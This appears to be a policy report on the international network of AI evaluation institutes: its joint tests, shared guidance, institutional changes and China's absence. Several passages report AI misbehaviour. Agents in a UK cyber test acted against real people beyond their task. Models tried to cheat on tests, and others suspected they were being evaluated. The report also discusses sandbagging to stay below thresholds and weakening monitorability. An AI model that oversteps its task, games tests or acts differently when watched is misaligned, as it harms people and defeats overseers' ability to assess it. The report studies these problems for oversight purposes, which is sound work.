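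The results of repeated attempts were less reassuring. On about half of the Intercode puzzles (49% for Model E and 57% for Model F), the models succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. A model scores much higher if one success in ten attempts counts as having the ability than if evaluators take the average. Both methods are legitimate, but an annex would need to specify one, because a developer near the threshold would prefer the average.

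Faulty test environments also affected the results. A keyword search found signs of problems such as missing files or failed connections in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. One puzzle's instructions gave the wrong file name, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. The scores may therefore understate what the models could do. The analysis also found that raising the temperature setting, which makes a model's output more random, worsened Model E's performance and hardly changed Model F's, but the list of key findings reverses the two models. Such an error does little harm in a research report, but in a treaty annex it could lead to years of legal dispute.

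Singapore and South Korea followed up one of the findings on their own. Singapore AISI (2026) explains that agents in the third exercise had trouble with sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports that the two institutes therefore tested whether agents could finish ordinary multi-step tasks without leaking such data. This format lets two interested members take up a question without waiting for the other eight, which treaty work does not usually allow.

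### A first shared text

The members' first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, July 2026), builds on NIST AI 800-2, American guidance on the same subject, and refers readers to it throughout. American preferences may also have shaped the document's scope. UK AISI had presented the members' February list of agreed points as a consensus on AI evaluations in general, while NIST had presented it as a consensus on automated evaluations. The July document covers only automated evaluations.

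After settling a test's purpose, evaluators should define exactly what they want to measure, which the members call the measurement construct, and explain why the chosen benchmark measures it. For example, multiple-choice chemistry questions may test what a model knows without testing whether it could guide someone through an experiment. Evaluators should also check whether the benchmark is too easy for current models and whether its questions may have leaked into their training data.

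To make results comparable, the members advised that evaluators always score answers the same way for every model. The prompts and settings used to obtain those answers can vary, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. How much they vary depends on the purpose of the test. This advice is sensible, but it leaves open the choice that produced the nine-point gap in the pilot, and an annex would have to settle it.

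The guidance on capability elicitation is more exact. Evaluators should divide the test questions into three separate groups:

- a handful of questions, perhaps two to five, for trying things out
- a tuning set, typically 70% to 80% of the questions, for improving prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20% to 30%, which they use only for the final score.

The separation matters because evaluators who adjust a prompt until it works on certain questions and then report the score on those same questions will overstate what the model can do. The members call this one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. They describe the percentages as a rule of thumb. Evaluators should also record each change they try, the reason for it and its effect.

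For the test itself, the members recommend starting with small runs to catch bugs, numbering each version of the test, and keeping full logs of what the model and any AI judge did. The records should include the model version, the company serving it and every relevant setting. Evaluators should check AI judges against human scoring on a representative sample and report the uncertainty in their results. Much of this advice relates to problems seen in the joint exercises, including Singapore's parsing trouble and the lenient judges.

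The document also has a glossary, for which the members had to negotiate technical terms. The network's term "capability elicitation" corresponds to "performance optimisation" in the American guidance. The members use "evaluation" for a set of tasks given to a model, and note that others call this a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole exercise. Treaty drafters spend a lot of time on definitions like these, and ten members with different institutions and languages agreed on this set.

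The network's members took about 20 months from its launch to produce guidance on a fairly easy kind of testing. The guidance does not cover how to interpret results or build a new test. It also leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, assessments that need subject experts, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise could not. A treaty on dangerous capabilities would depend heavily on these. The members say they may address some of them later.

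Almost every instruction uses "should", often with "where possible" or "consider" attached. Changing "should" to "shall" would bring back disagreements that the softer wording let the members avoid. The UK institute, which coordinates the network, is not currently pushing for that change. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute hopes its work with industry will later inform formal standards, but is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers.

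### What evaluators should reveal

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), is the most relevant to a treaty of the members' separate papers on open questions. It recommends that evaluators be as open as they can and disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty in the result and any conflict of interest.

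The paper also lists three things to withhold. Questions about biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or about cyberattacks, could help an attacker, and so could the details of a successful jailbreak. If evaluators publish a test set, developers may train on it, deliberately or not, and a good score would no longer mean much. ISED thinks evaluators would have to hold back a large share of the questions to reduce this last risk substantially. It suggests network members are well placed to keep these questions.

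It proposes to balance openness and secrecy by giving different readers different amounts of detail. The public would get enough to understand the result. Trusted bodies, such as governments and the network's members, could receive sensitive material under controls, and developers would learn about the weaknesses in their own models.

A treaty would strain this arrangement. A government whose leading company had just failed a test would want to see the questions, and the testers would have good reasons not to show them. Negotiators would have to decide which parties count as trusted, and what happens when one party doubts a result it cannot check. They might allow a small panel to inspect the secret questions, but they would still have to agree on its members.

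The other papers are less directly about treaties. Singapore's covers whole AI systems (a model plus the software around it) and recommends testing them in realistic environments and measuring how they reach a result as well as the result itself. France's advises evaluators with little time or money to start with the decision a test will inform, and to run light tests before expensive ones. ISED also lists a contribution from the EU AI Office's safety unit and cites it on choosing which risks to test for. Each institute wrote under its own name, which is a reasonable way to make progress on unsettled questions but leaves the network without a common answer to them.

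### What a treaty would need from a test

Parties to a treaty would need to get the same result when they repeat a test in different laboratories. The pilot is still the clearest evidence on this, and it is mildly encouraging because the institutes found out why their scores differed and removed most of the difference, though on a simple benchmark and an open model. They have not published a comparable result for a test of dangerous capabilities. Such tests are also harder to keep running. In August 2026 the UK institute reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had gone outside their task and taken action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and could resume most of its testing only around the start of October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

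The parties would also have to agree on error margins. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% confidence interval, the range that allows for chance in which questions were on the test, runs from 74% to 89%. A second model with 87 correct answers might be no better. The margin is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions. Evaluators would need about 1,350 questions to reduce the margin to two points either side of 83%. A score of 46% on the 156 tasks of the agent exercise has a margin of about eight points.

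This formula covers only the choice of questions. In the pilot, the British and American margins on GSM8K were around half a point, while Singapore's score changed by more than six points when the teams aligned their methods. An annex would therefore need a second allowance for differences between laboratories. Several institutes could estimate those differences by running the same test independently.

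Someone must then decide what happens when a model's range straddles the threshold. If an obligation begins only when the whole range is above the threshold, developers get the benefit of the doubt, and a small, imprecise test favours them. If it begins when any part of the range is above the threshold, some harmless models will be subject to it. Statisticians can calculate both options, but choosing between them is a political decision about which mistake is worse, and the network's guidance does not address it.

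A test score must also keep its meaning long enough to be used as a threshold. The pilot's benchmarks were already nearly saturated in 2024, because good models answered almost every question correctly. UK AISI has also detected cheating attempts by models in cyber tests, so a high score does not always reflect real ability. An annex would therefore need a way to replace saturated or unreliable tests, perhaps through incorporation by reference.

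### Models that suspect a test

The hardest requirement to meet is that a model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. In the 2025 agent exercise, annotators noticed a few cases in which an agent seemed to detect that its surroundings were simulated. There were at least two such cases for the larger model in English and five for the smaller one. One agent produced a fake identity on request and added that people should use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". Much of this was due to crude simulated tools, and the institutes recommended more realistic ones.

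By the end of 2026 the problem was much larger. The UK institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). An alignment evaluation tests whether a model acts as its developers intend, for example whether it deceives its users or works around restrictions. The two findings come from different models and different tests, so they do not measure a trend, but they suggest that making tests more realistic will not solve the problem on its own.

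A model that considers whether it is being tested does not necessarily change its behaviour, but a rate of 96% makes it difficult to tell whether it does. The natural check is to compare how the model acts when it suspects a test with how it acts when it does not, and only 40 cases in every 1,000 would be in the second group. Those 40 may also be unusual in other ways.

A model might behave well only when it is being tested, or it might deliberately do badly on a test of ability and so stay below a threshold. The 96% figure is relevant mainly to the first problem. A threshold for training compute would avoid both problems, because a model cannot change how much compute was used to train it, but compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

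The network asks only that evaluators report any suspicion of being tested that a model expresses and discuss how it might affect the result. The members add that a model may suspect a test without mentioning it, and that measuring this is still a research problem. A treaty annex that excluded results whenever a model expressed suspicion would exclude nearly every alignment test of a model like Mythos 5.2. If the annex required only a note in the report, a government could dispute any unwelcome result by pointing to the note.

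Evaluators detect a model's suspicion that it is being tested largely by reading the reasoning it writes before acting, and this evidence may be becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than the UK institute had expected. A treaty that relied on behavioural tests alone would therefore be risky. Negotiators could combine such tests with compute records, inspections and incident reports, though most of these are outside the network's current work.

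### Willing participants

The governments in every network-wide exercise wanted it to succeed. Anyone could download most of the models tested, and in the second and third exercises the institutes did not reveal which model earned which score. They repeatedly said that the scores were not the main point. No company faced a new duty because of the results, and no government had a reason to challenge them. Under those conditions, the institutes showed that they can agree on methods, find each other's errors and write down the lessons together, which is most of what a first draft of a testing annex requires.

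It is unknown whether the institutes could test models together as rivals. If a score decided whether a country's leading company could release a product, its institute might come under pressure to use a gentler prompt, report the average of ten attempts instead of the best, or apply a narrower definition of harmful output. Each choice would be defensible under the network's guidance. Seismologists from rival states held joint trials before the nuclear test ban, but the institutes have so far tested only with partners.

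The institutes have not jointly tested a model against its owner's wishes. An institute can download an open model or pay for access to a commercial one. To test an unreleased model, it needs the developer to provide access, and often to switch off safeguards so that evaluators can see the model's full abilities. A developer that objected could refuse, delay or supply a weaker version. The network suggests detecting a degraded model by comparing its results with published scores, including the developer's own. That is a sound way to catch an accidental fault, but it would not catch a developer that had understated the model's scores. A treaty would need a right of access and some way to verify that the model under test is the one the company uses, and the joint exercises have not tried out either.

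## How the member institutes have been renamed, led and funded

A treaty drafting body needs to keep its staff for years, and other countries need to trust that ministers do not dictate the test results. Most of the network's member institutes are less than three years old, and two governments have already changed theirs considerably.

The network, the UK institute and the US centre have changed their names four times in total since early 2025, and none of them now has "safety" in its name.

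| Date | Body | Old name | New name |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | UK institute | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | US centre | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| December 2025 | The network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
| By October 2026 | US centre | CAISI | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

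### What changed with the names

The British renaming affected the institute's work least. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* describes the new name as signalling a focus on national security. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change, although the government also announced a new team on the criminal misuse of AI.

Kyle's statement has held up fairly well. The institute led the cyberattack tests in the network's 2025 agent exercise, which suits a security institute, but it has also kept studying how models behave and whether people can still oversee them. Researchers called both subjects AI safety long before the institute existed.

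The American change in June 2025 went further. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, complained that regulation had been used "under the guise of national security", and his department gave the centre new tasks. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's own page, now lists them. The centre is to be industry's main government contact for testing, help develop voluntary standards, and evaluate "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also compares American AI systems with those of adversaries and looks for backdoors in the foreign ones.

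One item on the list that bears directly on a treaty requires the centre to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and to work with other NIST staff to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. Its staff could still help to write a treaty that the US government wanted. But if they proposed a narrow definition of, say, a dangerous cyber capability, the other members would have reason to wonder whether they chose it because it was easier to measure or because it spared American companies.

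In practice, the centre's priorities match the list. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) gave five focus areas, including tracking competition with China and shaping "the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI". None of the five mentions rules shared with other countries. In April the centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. It has also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, evaluate AI systems before agencies use them.

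The centre continued to cooperate abroad, however. NIST's list of AI news includes joint work with the UK institute in 2026 and the network's key practices for evaluation. The US did not take part in the network's second joint exercise, but the new remit cannot explain that absence because the members published the exercise four months before the centre changed its name.

The centre's latest name follows from a change in the government's term for AI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Federal agencies must now use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official communications (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The tasks on the centre's page are almost the same as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI", so its remit hardly changed this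 time.

The new vocabulary could still cause confusion in a treaty. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for an AI system far more capable than any human, and some campaigners want governments to prohibit developing one. American official documents now use the term for systems as limited as a customer-service chatbot, while the network's shared glossary uses "AI". Negotiators could solve this by defining the term, but they would have to notice every place where an American text and a foreign one used the same word differently.

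The members also decided to rename the network itself. The UK Government said that the change reflected "long-term priorities and pace of AI development", and that members would "re-double their shared focus" on the science of measurement. MLex reported it under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The members' work has moved toward what the new name describes. Since December 2025 they have produced written guidance on evaluation, whereas in the year before they mostly reported on joint tests.

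The new name arguably suits work on a technical annex better than the old one, because an annex would need the network for measurement. It also probably makes membership easier to defend in Washington, where the president has opposed global rules on AI. But a body that presents itself as a group of measurement scientists has a weaker claim to draft a whole treaty.

### Two readings of "security"

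Critics of the move from safety to security can argue that "security" covers less than "safety". The network's second joint exercise covered privacy and intellectual property as well as violent crime. An agenda limited to national security would offer less to some member countries, whose main worries about AI may have little to do with weapons. States also often pursue security against each other. A centre whose job includes assessing "adversary" systems is meant to learn things the adversary does not know, so it has good reason not to share its best methods.

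The more hopeful reading is that a focus on security has brought the institutes closer to the subjects of arms control. Governments have already made treaties on chemical and biological weapons, often with rivals, because each side feared what the other might do. Domestic law can deal with most questions of fairness and consumer protection in AI, but it cannot by itself protect a country from a foreign model that helps someone make a pathogen. Security officials are also used to questions such as how to verify a promise made by a country they distrust.

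NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) gives some support to this reading. It sets out ten voluntary practices for AI developers to handle incidents in which AI agents do things nobody told them to do. The US centre wrote it with the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. The practices include technical controls, monitoring, shutting down the unwanted activity, checking containment before the agent resumes work, and notifying the government.

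The three agencies defined an incident as significant "uninstructed actions" by one or more agents that compromise the limits an operator has set on a task, or the operator's arrangements for human oversight. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. A treaty that required governments to warn each other about AI agents out of control would need such a definition, and the American one is a usable start. It also covers loss of control over AI, which some people expected to be dropped along with the word "safety".

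But some governments would be reluctant to adopt even a sensible procedure if the NSA had helped to write it. People who work closely with intelligence agencies also tend to have more information that they cannot share. The centre's remit limits this difficulty somewhat, since it covers "unclassified evaluations", whose results staff could in principle show to colleagues abroad.

Both readings fit some of the evidence. The UK institute has taken on subjects close to arms control and has so far kept its work on how AI systems behave. The US centre studies many of the same dangers, but under instructions that put American advantage first. If a treaty dealt only with a few extreme capabilities, the institutes' shared interest in cyber, biological and chemical risks would help its drafters. Drafters of a broader treaty would need expertise in subjects missing from the US centre's list of tasks.

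### Who runs the US centre

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November 2026, says that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. A new director started in April 2026 and lost the job within days. The next one resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as the centre's acting director.

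A drafting team can survive a change of director, because the specialists who know why a test procedure is worded as it is usually work several levels below. There is some evidence that the American centre's team did survive. The network's first best-practice document appeared in July 2026, not long after the trouble in April, and the members based much of it on American guidance. But ABC News also mentions departures from the centre. The Japanese institute estimates that the centre has about 60 people, so it may have only one or two who know a given subject well.

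Changes of leadership matter more when members must settle a disagreement. A technical specialist can recommend a compromise on how to score repeated attempts, but someone with authority has to accept it for the centre. An acting director who also runs NIST has little time for this, and a permanent successor could reopen the question. If drafting took four or five years, partners might have to negotiate the same definition with several American leaders.

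It is also unclear whom the leaders answer to. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports, citing the news site The Information, that the administration planned in October to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. The same month, Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, responsible for coordinating federal work on AI.

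Two former government officials gave the Associated Press a slightly different account. They said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, while the centre remained part of the Commerce Department. The two accounts are compatible, but both rely on anonymous sources, and neither shows how the arrangement works from day to day.

The Commerce Secretary already had a good deal of influence over the centre's testing. In June 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that these built on earlier partnerships, which the centre had renegotiated to match the Secretary's directives. Because companies take part voluntarily, the centre has to satisfy the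 developers as well as the Secretary.

Some critics worry that the White House could have the centre's findings changed or toned down to please the technology industry. ABC News gives no example of this happening, but the suspicion alone would damage treaty work. If the US centre reported that an American model fell just below a threshold, other governments would want to know who had seen the result before publication and whether anyone had asked for the test to be rerun.

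### What the centre may publish

The centre has stopped some kinds of publication but not others, although the Associated Press reported that it had stopped publishing its research. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the centre to stop issuing public reports on the capabilities of leading AI models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had ended.

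The centre has continued to publish guidance, including the practices for handling incidents. In late November it released a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), on measuring uplift, meaning how much an AI system improves what a person can do. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift is one of the subjects the network's July document left out. If the members again build on an American guide, a centre without a permanent director will have written much of the next common text too.

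The centre also published at least one assessment after the reported order. Its page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. This suggests that the restriction applied mainly to American models, although a single case is weak evidence.

If so, the remaining reports would be of limited use to treaty drafters. To choose a threshold, governments need to see which models would fall above and below it, and American companies make many of the most capable ones. Scores for Chinese models alone would not be enough, and Chinese officials would be unlikely to accept them as neutral. The UK institute fills part of the gap by testing American models and publishing some of its findings.

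The administration has also kept its own testing rules private. It completed a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for related records under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The White House's cyber office later declined to hand over key documents anyway, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

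Test questions can be worth keeping secret, as Canada's paper for the network argued, but a testing framework could not stay secret under a treaty, because every party would have to know who tests which models, when, and what happens after a bad result. American experts could not easily propose an annex based on their own country's practice if they were not allowed to describe it.

### Would the White House bring weight and money?

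Some people told the Associated Press that moving the centre closer to the president could make it more prominent and perhaps better funded. According to Reuters, a White House official explained the move to The Information by saying that coordination with the Commerce Department had gone badly and that the centre's leaders needed to be nearer to the people who make decisions about AI.

The argument is stronger for treaty work than for most of what the centre does. The centre's staff need clearance before they negotiate, and someone who works near the president's advisers could probably get it faster than the acting head of an office inside NIST. That person would also know what the president was likely to accept, so the network would be less likely to spend a year on a text that the White House then rejected.

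The value of closeness to the White House also depends on the job. Negotiators are supposed to take instructions from their government, so moving the centre's leaders to the White House would make them more useful as advisers to an American delegation. It would also make them less convincing as neutral drafters of an annex, because other countries need to believe that a test procedure would be the same whoever was president.

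Congress decides how much money the centre gets. The president can ask for more, and a request from people close to him would carry weight. So far there is no sign of an increase. The Associated Press gave the centre's budget as $10 million about seven months after Kratsios and Cairncross were invited to help run it. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because Congress had set the 2026 budget before they arrived, so the 2027 budget will be a better test.

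The centre's record on influence is also discouraging, as its prominence has not so far protected its staff or their right to publish. In the same months, it lost two directors and had to stop reporting on leading models. The new managers cannot fairly be blamed for all of this, since the Commerce Department was still in charge and Reuters' account mentions friction between them and the department.

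The three officials might also take the centre's influence with them. Their advice would reach the president's staff more quickly, but the people who run the tests would remain at NIST with fewer experienced leaders. White House jobs usually end when a president leaves office, which will next happen by January 2029. A treaty negotiation that began in 2027 could easily continue past that date.

### The bills in Congress

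The administration can currently rename the centre, change its tasks or move its leaders without a vote in Congress. Congress could give the centre a firmer position by establishing it in law. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would do this. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

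Authorising six years of funding only sets a limit on what Congress may later provide. Lawmakers still have to appropriate the money in annual spending bills, and they can appropriate less. For 2026 they gave the centre up to $10 million. Funding guaranteed for six years would suit a long drafting job far better than this yearly process.

Obernolte himself called the $20 million "insufficient". He proposed an amendment to provide $100 million a year, which would have given the centre slightly more than the UK institute, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported a higher figure and would work on it later.

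The vote shows that the centre has support in both parties, and that this support does not depend on its closeness to the president. But the bill still needed votes in the full House and the Senate, and the president's signature. It had evidently not taken effect by November, when the centre had neither the name nor the funding set out in the bill. Obernolte was also working on a wider AI bill that would have combined the centre's legal status with limits on state AI laws, a much more divisive subject.

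The Senate's spending plans for 2027 are also at the committee stage. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $81 billion for departments and agencies including NIST and the White House science office. It supports AI research at NIST and elsewhere as a way to "enhance American competitiveness". Such a statement explains what a committee wants and guides the agencies, but the money becomes available only when both chambers pass a bill and the president signs it.

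Even Obernolte's $100 million would be little more than a thousandth of the Senate bill's total. A general lack of money therefore does not explain the centre's small budget well, and lawmakers have not yet decided that they want a large one.

### The other members

The UK institute has by far the largest budget of the members whose budgets are easy to compare. The Associated Press's ratio implies that it gets roughly $80 million a year, or about $400,000 for each of its roughly 200 staff, compared with about $170,000 per person at the US centre. These figures are crude because budgets may also cover computing power and outside research, but they suggest that the UK institute could spare staff for a long drafting project and the US centre could not.

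Other governments have promised smaller sums. Canada announced C$50 million over five years when it launched its institute in November 2024. A year later, Australia decided to set up an institute and promised it A$29.9 million. Governments count different things in these figures, so ranking them would be unwise. Canada's average of C$10 million a year can pay for several good specialists, and a testing annex would not need hundreds of authors. But smaller institutes would struggle if their best people had to leave their normal work for months at a time.

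The members differ in legal status as well as budget. The EU AI Office probably has the most secure position, because it carries out duties that the AI Act gives the European Commission, and the Commission cannot repeal the Act alone. France created its institute in early 2025 as a partnership of existing public bodies, without a new legal entity. South Korea and Singapore placed theirs in research organisations. This may give the staff some independence from ministers, but it also leaves them further from the officials who would instruct a treaty delegation.

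British ministers changed their institute's name and emphasis with an announcement in 2025 and could do so again, so its large budget does not make it independent. If a future government wanted it to concentrate on economic growth or domestic crime, the staff who now coordinate the network could be reassigned.

### A network without an office

The network appears to have no budget and no permanent staff. The founding documents created neither, and Britain's December 2025 announcement of the new name mentioned no common fund or secretariat. Each member presumably pays for its own staff to attend meetings, run tests and comment on drafts.

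The UK institute does at least some of the work of a secretariat. It has published the network's lists of agreed points and announced the network's guidance. When it became coordinator, its interim director, Adam Beaumont, said in the UK Government's announcement that it would focus on "supporting partners" as they develop practical tests. The announcement did not specify how long the role would last, how the members could replace the coordinator, or whether the coordinator could decide anything on their behalf.

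This arrangement has worked for a document of modest length among ten partners. The network also kept going when its leadership passed from the US to the UK, which is some evidence that it does not depend on a single member. Drafting a treaty would require more support. Someone would have to keep the authoritative version, record who proposed each change and why, arrange legal review and translation, and answer questions from governments that joined the talks late. Support would still be needed years later, when a party asked what a definition in the annex was meant to cover.

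The UK institute probably has enough people to do this for a while. But it would be using British public money to serve other governments, and British ministers could stop paying. Countries outside the network might also object to a text that a British ministry kept, even if they trusted the scientists who wrote it. The members could reduce both problems by sharing the cost of a small office and lending it staff from several institutes, or by asking an existing international organisation to host it. Either would require a decision from their governments, because the institutes cannot commit other departments' money.

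## China's absence and the direct talks between Washington and Beijing

China is not in the network, although it has more of the computing power used for advanced AI than any member except the United States. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations scientific panel's July 2026 estimate that the US had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. A treaty meant to limit the most dangerous systems would need both countries. The two governments have instead held direct talks on AI, and in 2026 they put trade and finance officials in charge of them.

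### Why China is outside the network

China did not sign the Seoul statement from which the network grew. Nothing in the network's mission statement bars it from joining, however.

The obstacle to including China was mostly political. Shortly before the network's launch, the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a commentary by Adan, Guest and Araujo. They expected the US and its allies to be reluctant to include the Chinese government, and noted that the US in particular had raised concerns about how China might misuse AI. China also had no official national institute at the time.

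Relations over AI have since become more difficult. The US centre's tasks now include evaluating the AI systems of "adversary" countries. In June 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling an Anthropic model, which means training its own model on that model's output (Chen, 2026, *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to its Mythos model (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*).

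Joint testing would still be possible. The network has mostly tested models that anyone can download, and almost all Chinese models can be downloaded too. A Chinese laboratory could therefore run the same tests as the members without access to any closed American model.

### Possible Chinese counterparts

Several Chinese organisations do part of a member institute's job, and Adan and colleagues suggested three of them. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the industry ministry, tests AI models on a platform called Fangsheng. The government-backed Shanghai AI Lab built OpenCompass, a widely used evaluation platform, and a set of safety tests covering biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance studies policy and brings Chinese and foreign experts together.

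CAICT most resembles the UK institute in its place within government. The Shanghai AI Lab's technical work is probably closer to the UK institute's, although safety is not the lab's main subject. In February 2025 these and other Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. Because it is a coalition, a foreign partner would still have to find out which members could run a test and which could speak to ministers.

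China has had little contact with the network. Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, hinted before the launch that she would invite Chinese scientists to San Francisco, but no Chinese body took part in the pilot or the two larger joint exercises. In July 2026, at a UN summit in Geneva, CAICT started an initiative that asked organisations around the world to pool their evaluation capabilities and benchmarks, which is close to what the network does for its members. An institute could respond to that invitation without anyone having to decide whether China should join the network.

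### The IAPS proposal

Adan and colleagues proposed three levels of membership. Core members would be countries with established institutes. They would vote, lead working groups and have access to everything the network shared. Associate members would be countries that joined working groups and received selected material but had no vote. Observers, such as universities, companies and international organisations, would contribute to particular projects.

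China could join as an associate. Its government would then work with the members where their interests overlap, and the core members would not have to discuss subjects such as human rights with it. The UK did something similar at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, where it invited Chinese officials to some meetings but not others. If the members did not want the Chinese government to take part, they could admit individual Chinese scientists or institutions as observers.

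The case for admitting China rests mainly on its position in AI development. Chinese companies build models close to the most advanced ones, and an autonomous cyberattack can cross any border. Chinese participation would also make companies in different countries more likely to follow compatible safety standards. Adan and colleagues recommended starting with projects of fixed length, so that any problems would end with the project and members would know more before deciding whether to continue.

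The case against Chinese participation is that some of the institutes' most useful knowledge is also the riskiest to share. Better capability elicitation could help a rival get more out of its own models, and tests of cyberattack skills can involve classified information. Adan and colleagues thought methods for national security tests might be best shared only among institutes whose governments already exchange intelligence. This seriously limits treaty work, because an annex on dangerous capabilities would rely on those tests. Chinese experts could help with definitions, scoring rules and report templates, but they would have to accept the results of the most sensitive tests without checking them.

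Beijing might not want a non-voting seat either. Shortly before the September talks, Chen reported, a blog affiliated with Chinese state media insisted that any limits on the most advanced AI should apply equally to Chinese and American models. If the government shares that view, it would probably not accept such a seat in the group writing the rules.

Observer status for individual institutions avoids much of this difficulty. Neither a Tsinghua professor nor the director of a member institute can commit a government, so the two could draft a measurement procedure on fairly equal terms. The members might not need to agree on observers before one of them works with a Chinese institution. Singapore and South Korea ran their 2026 test of data leaks without the other eight members, and either could try the same format with a Chinese laboratory.

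### Earlier talks and unofficial channels

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a National Security Council director and a State Department envoy led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the Americans brought technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and that the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

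Later that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next American administration.

Unofficial contacts continued. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, co-chairs a "Track II" dialogue on AI, in which private experts talk without representing their governments. In 2026 he sounded out Chinese counterparts on American proposals for the official talks. Participants in a "Track 1.5" meeting, which mixes officials with outsiders, discussed safeguards for AI in Beijing in late August. Such meetings suit technical questions quite well because nobody has to defend a national position, but participants cannot promise that either government will adopt what they work out.

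The two countries also meet at the United Nations. All 193 member states could attend the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, and a second session is due in New York in May 2027. Tanner and colleagues report that some participants at a later expert discussion found the Geneva talks abstract. In the organisers' consultations before the Geneva session, governments ranked help with building AI capacity as their first priority, while most other groups put safety first.

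### The dialogue and the incident channel

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume government talks on AI. The first round took place during trade talks in New York in September. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer led the American one (China Daily, *China, US delegations hold trade talks in New York*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the round the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism" (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

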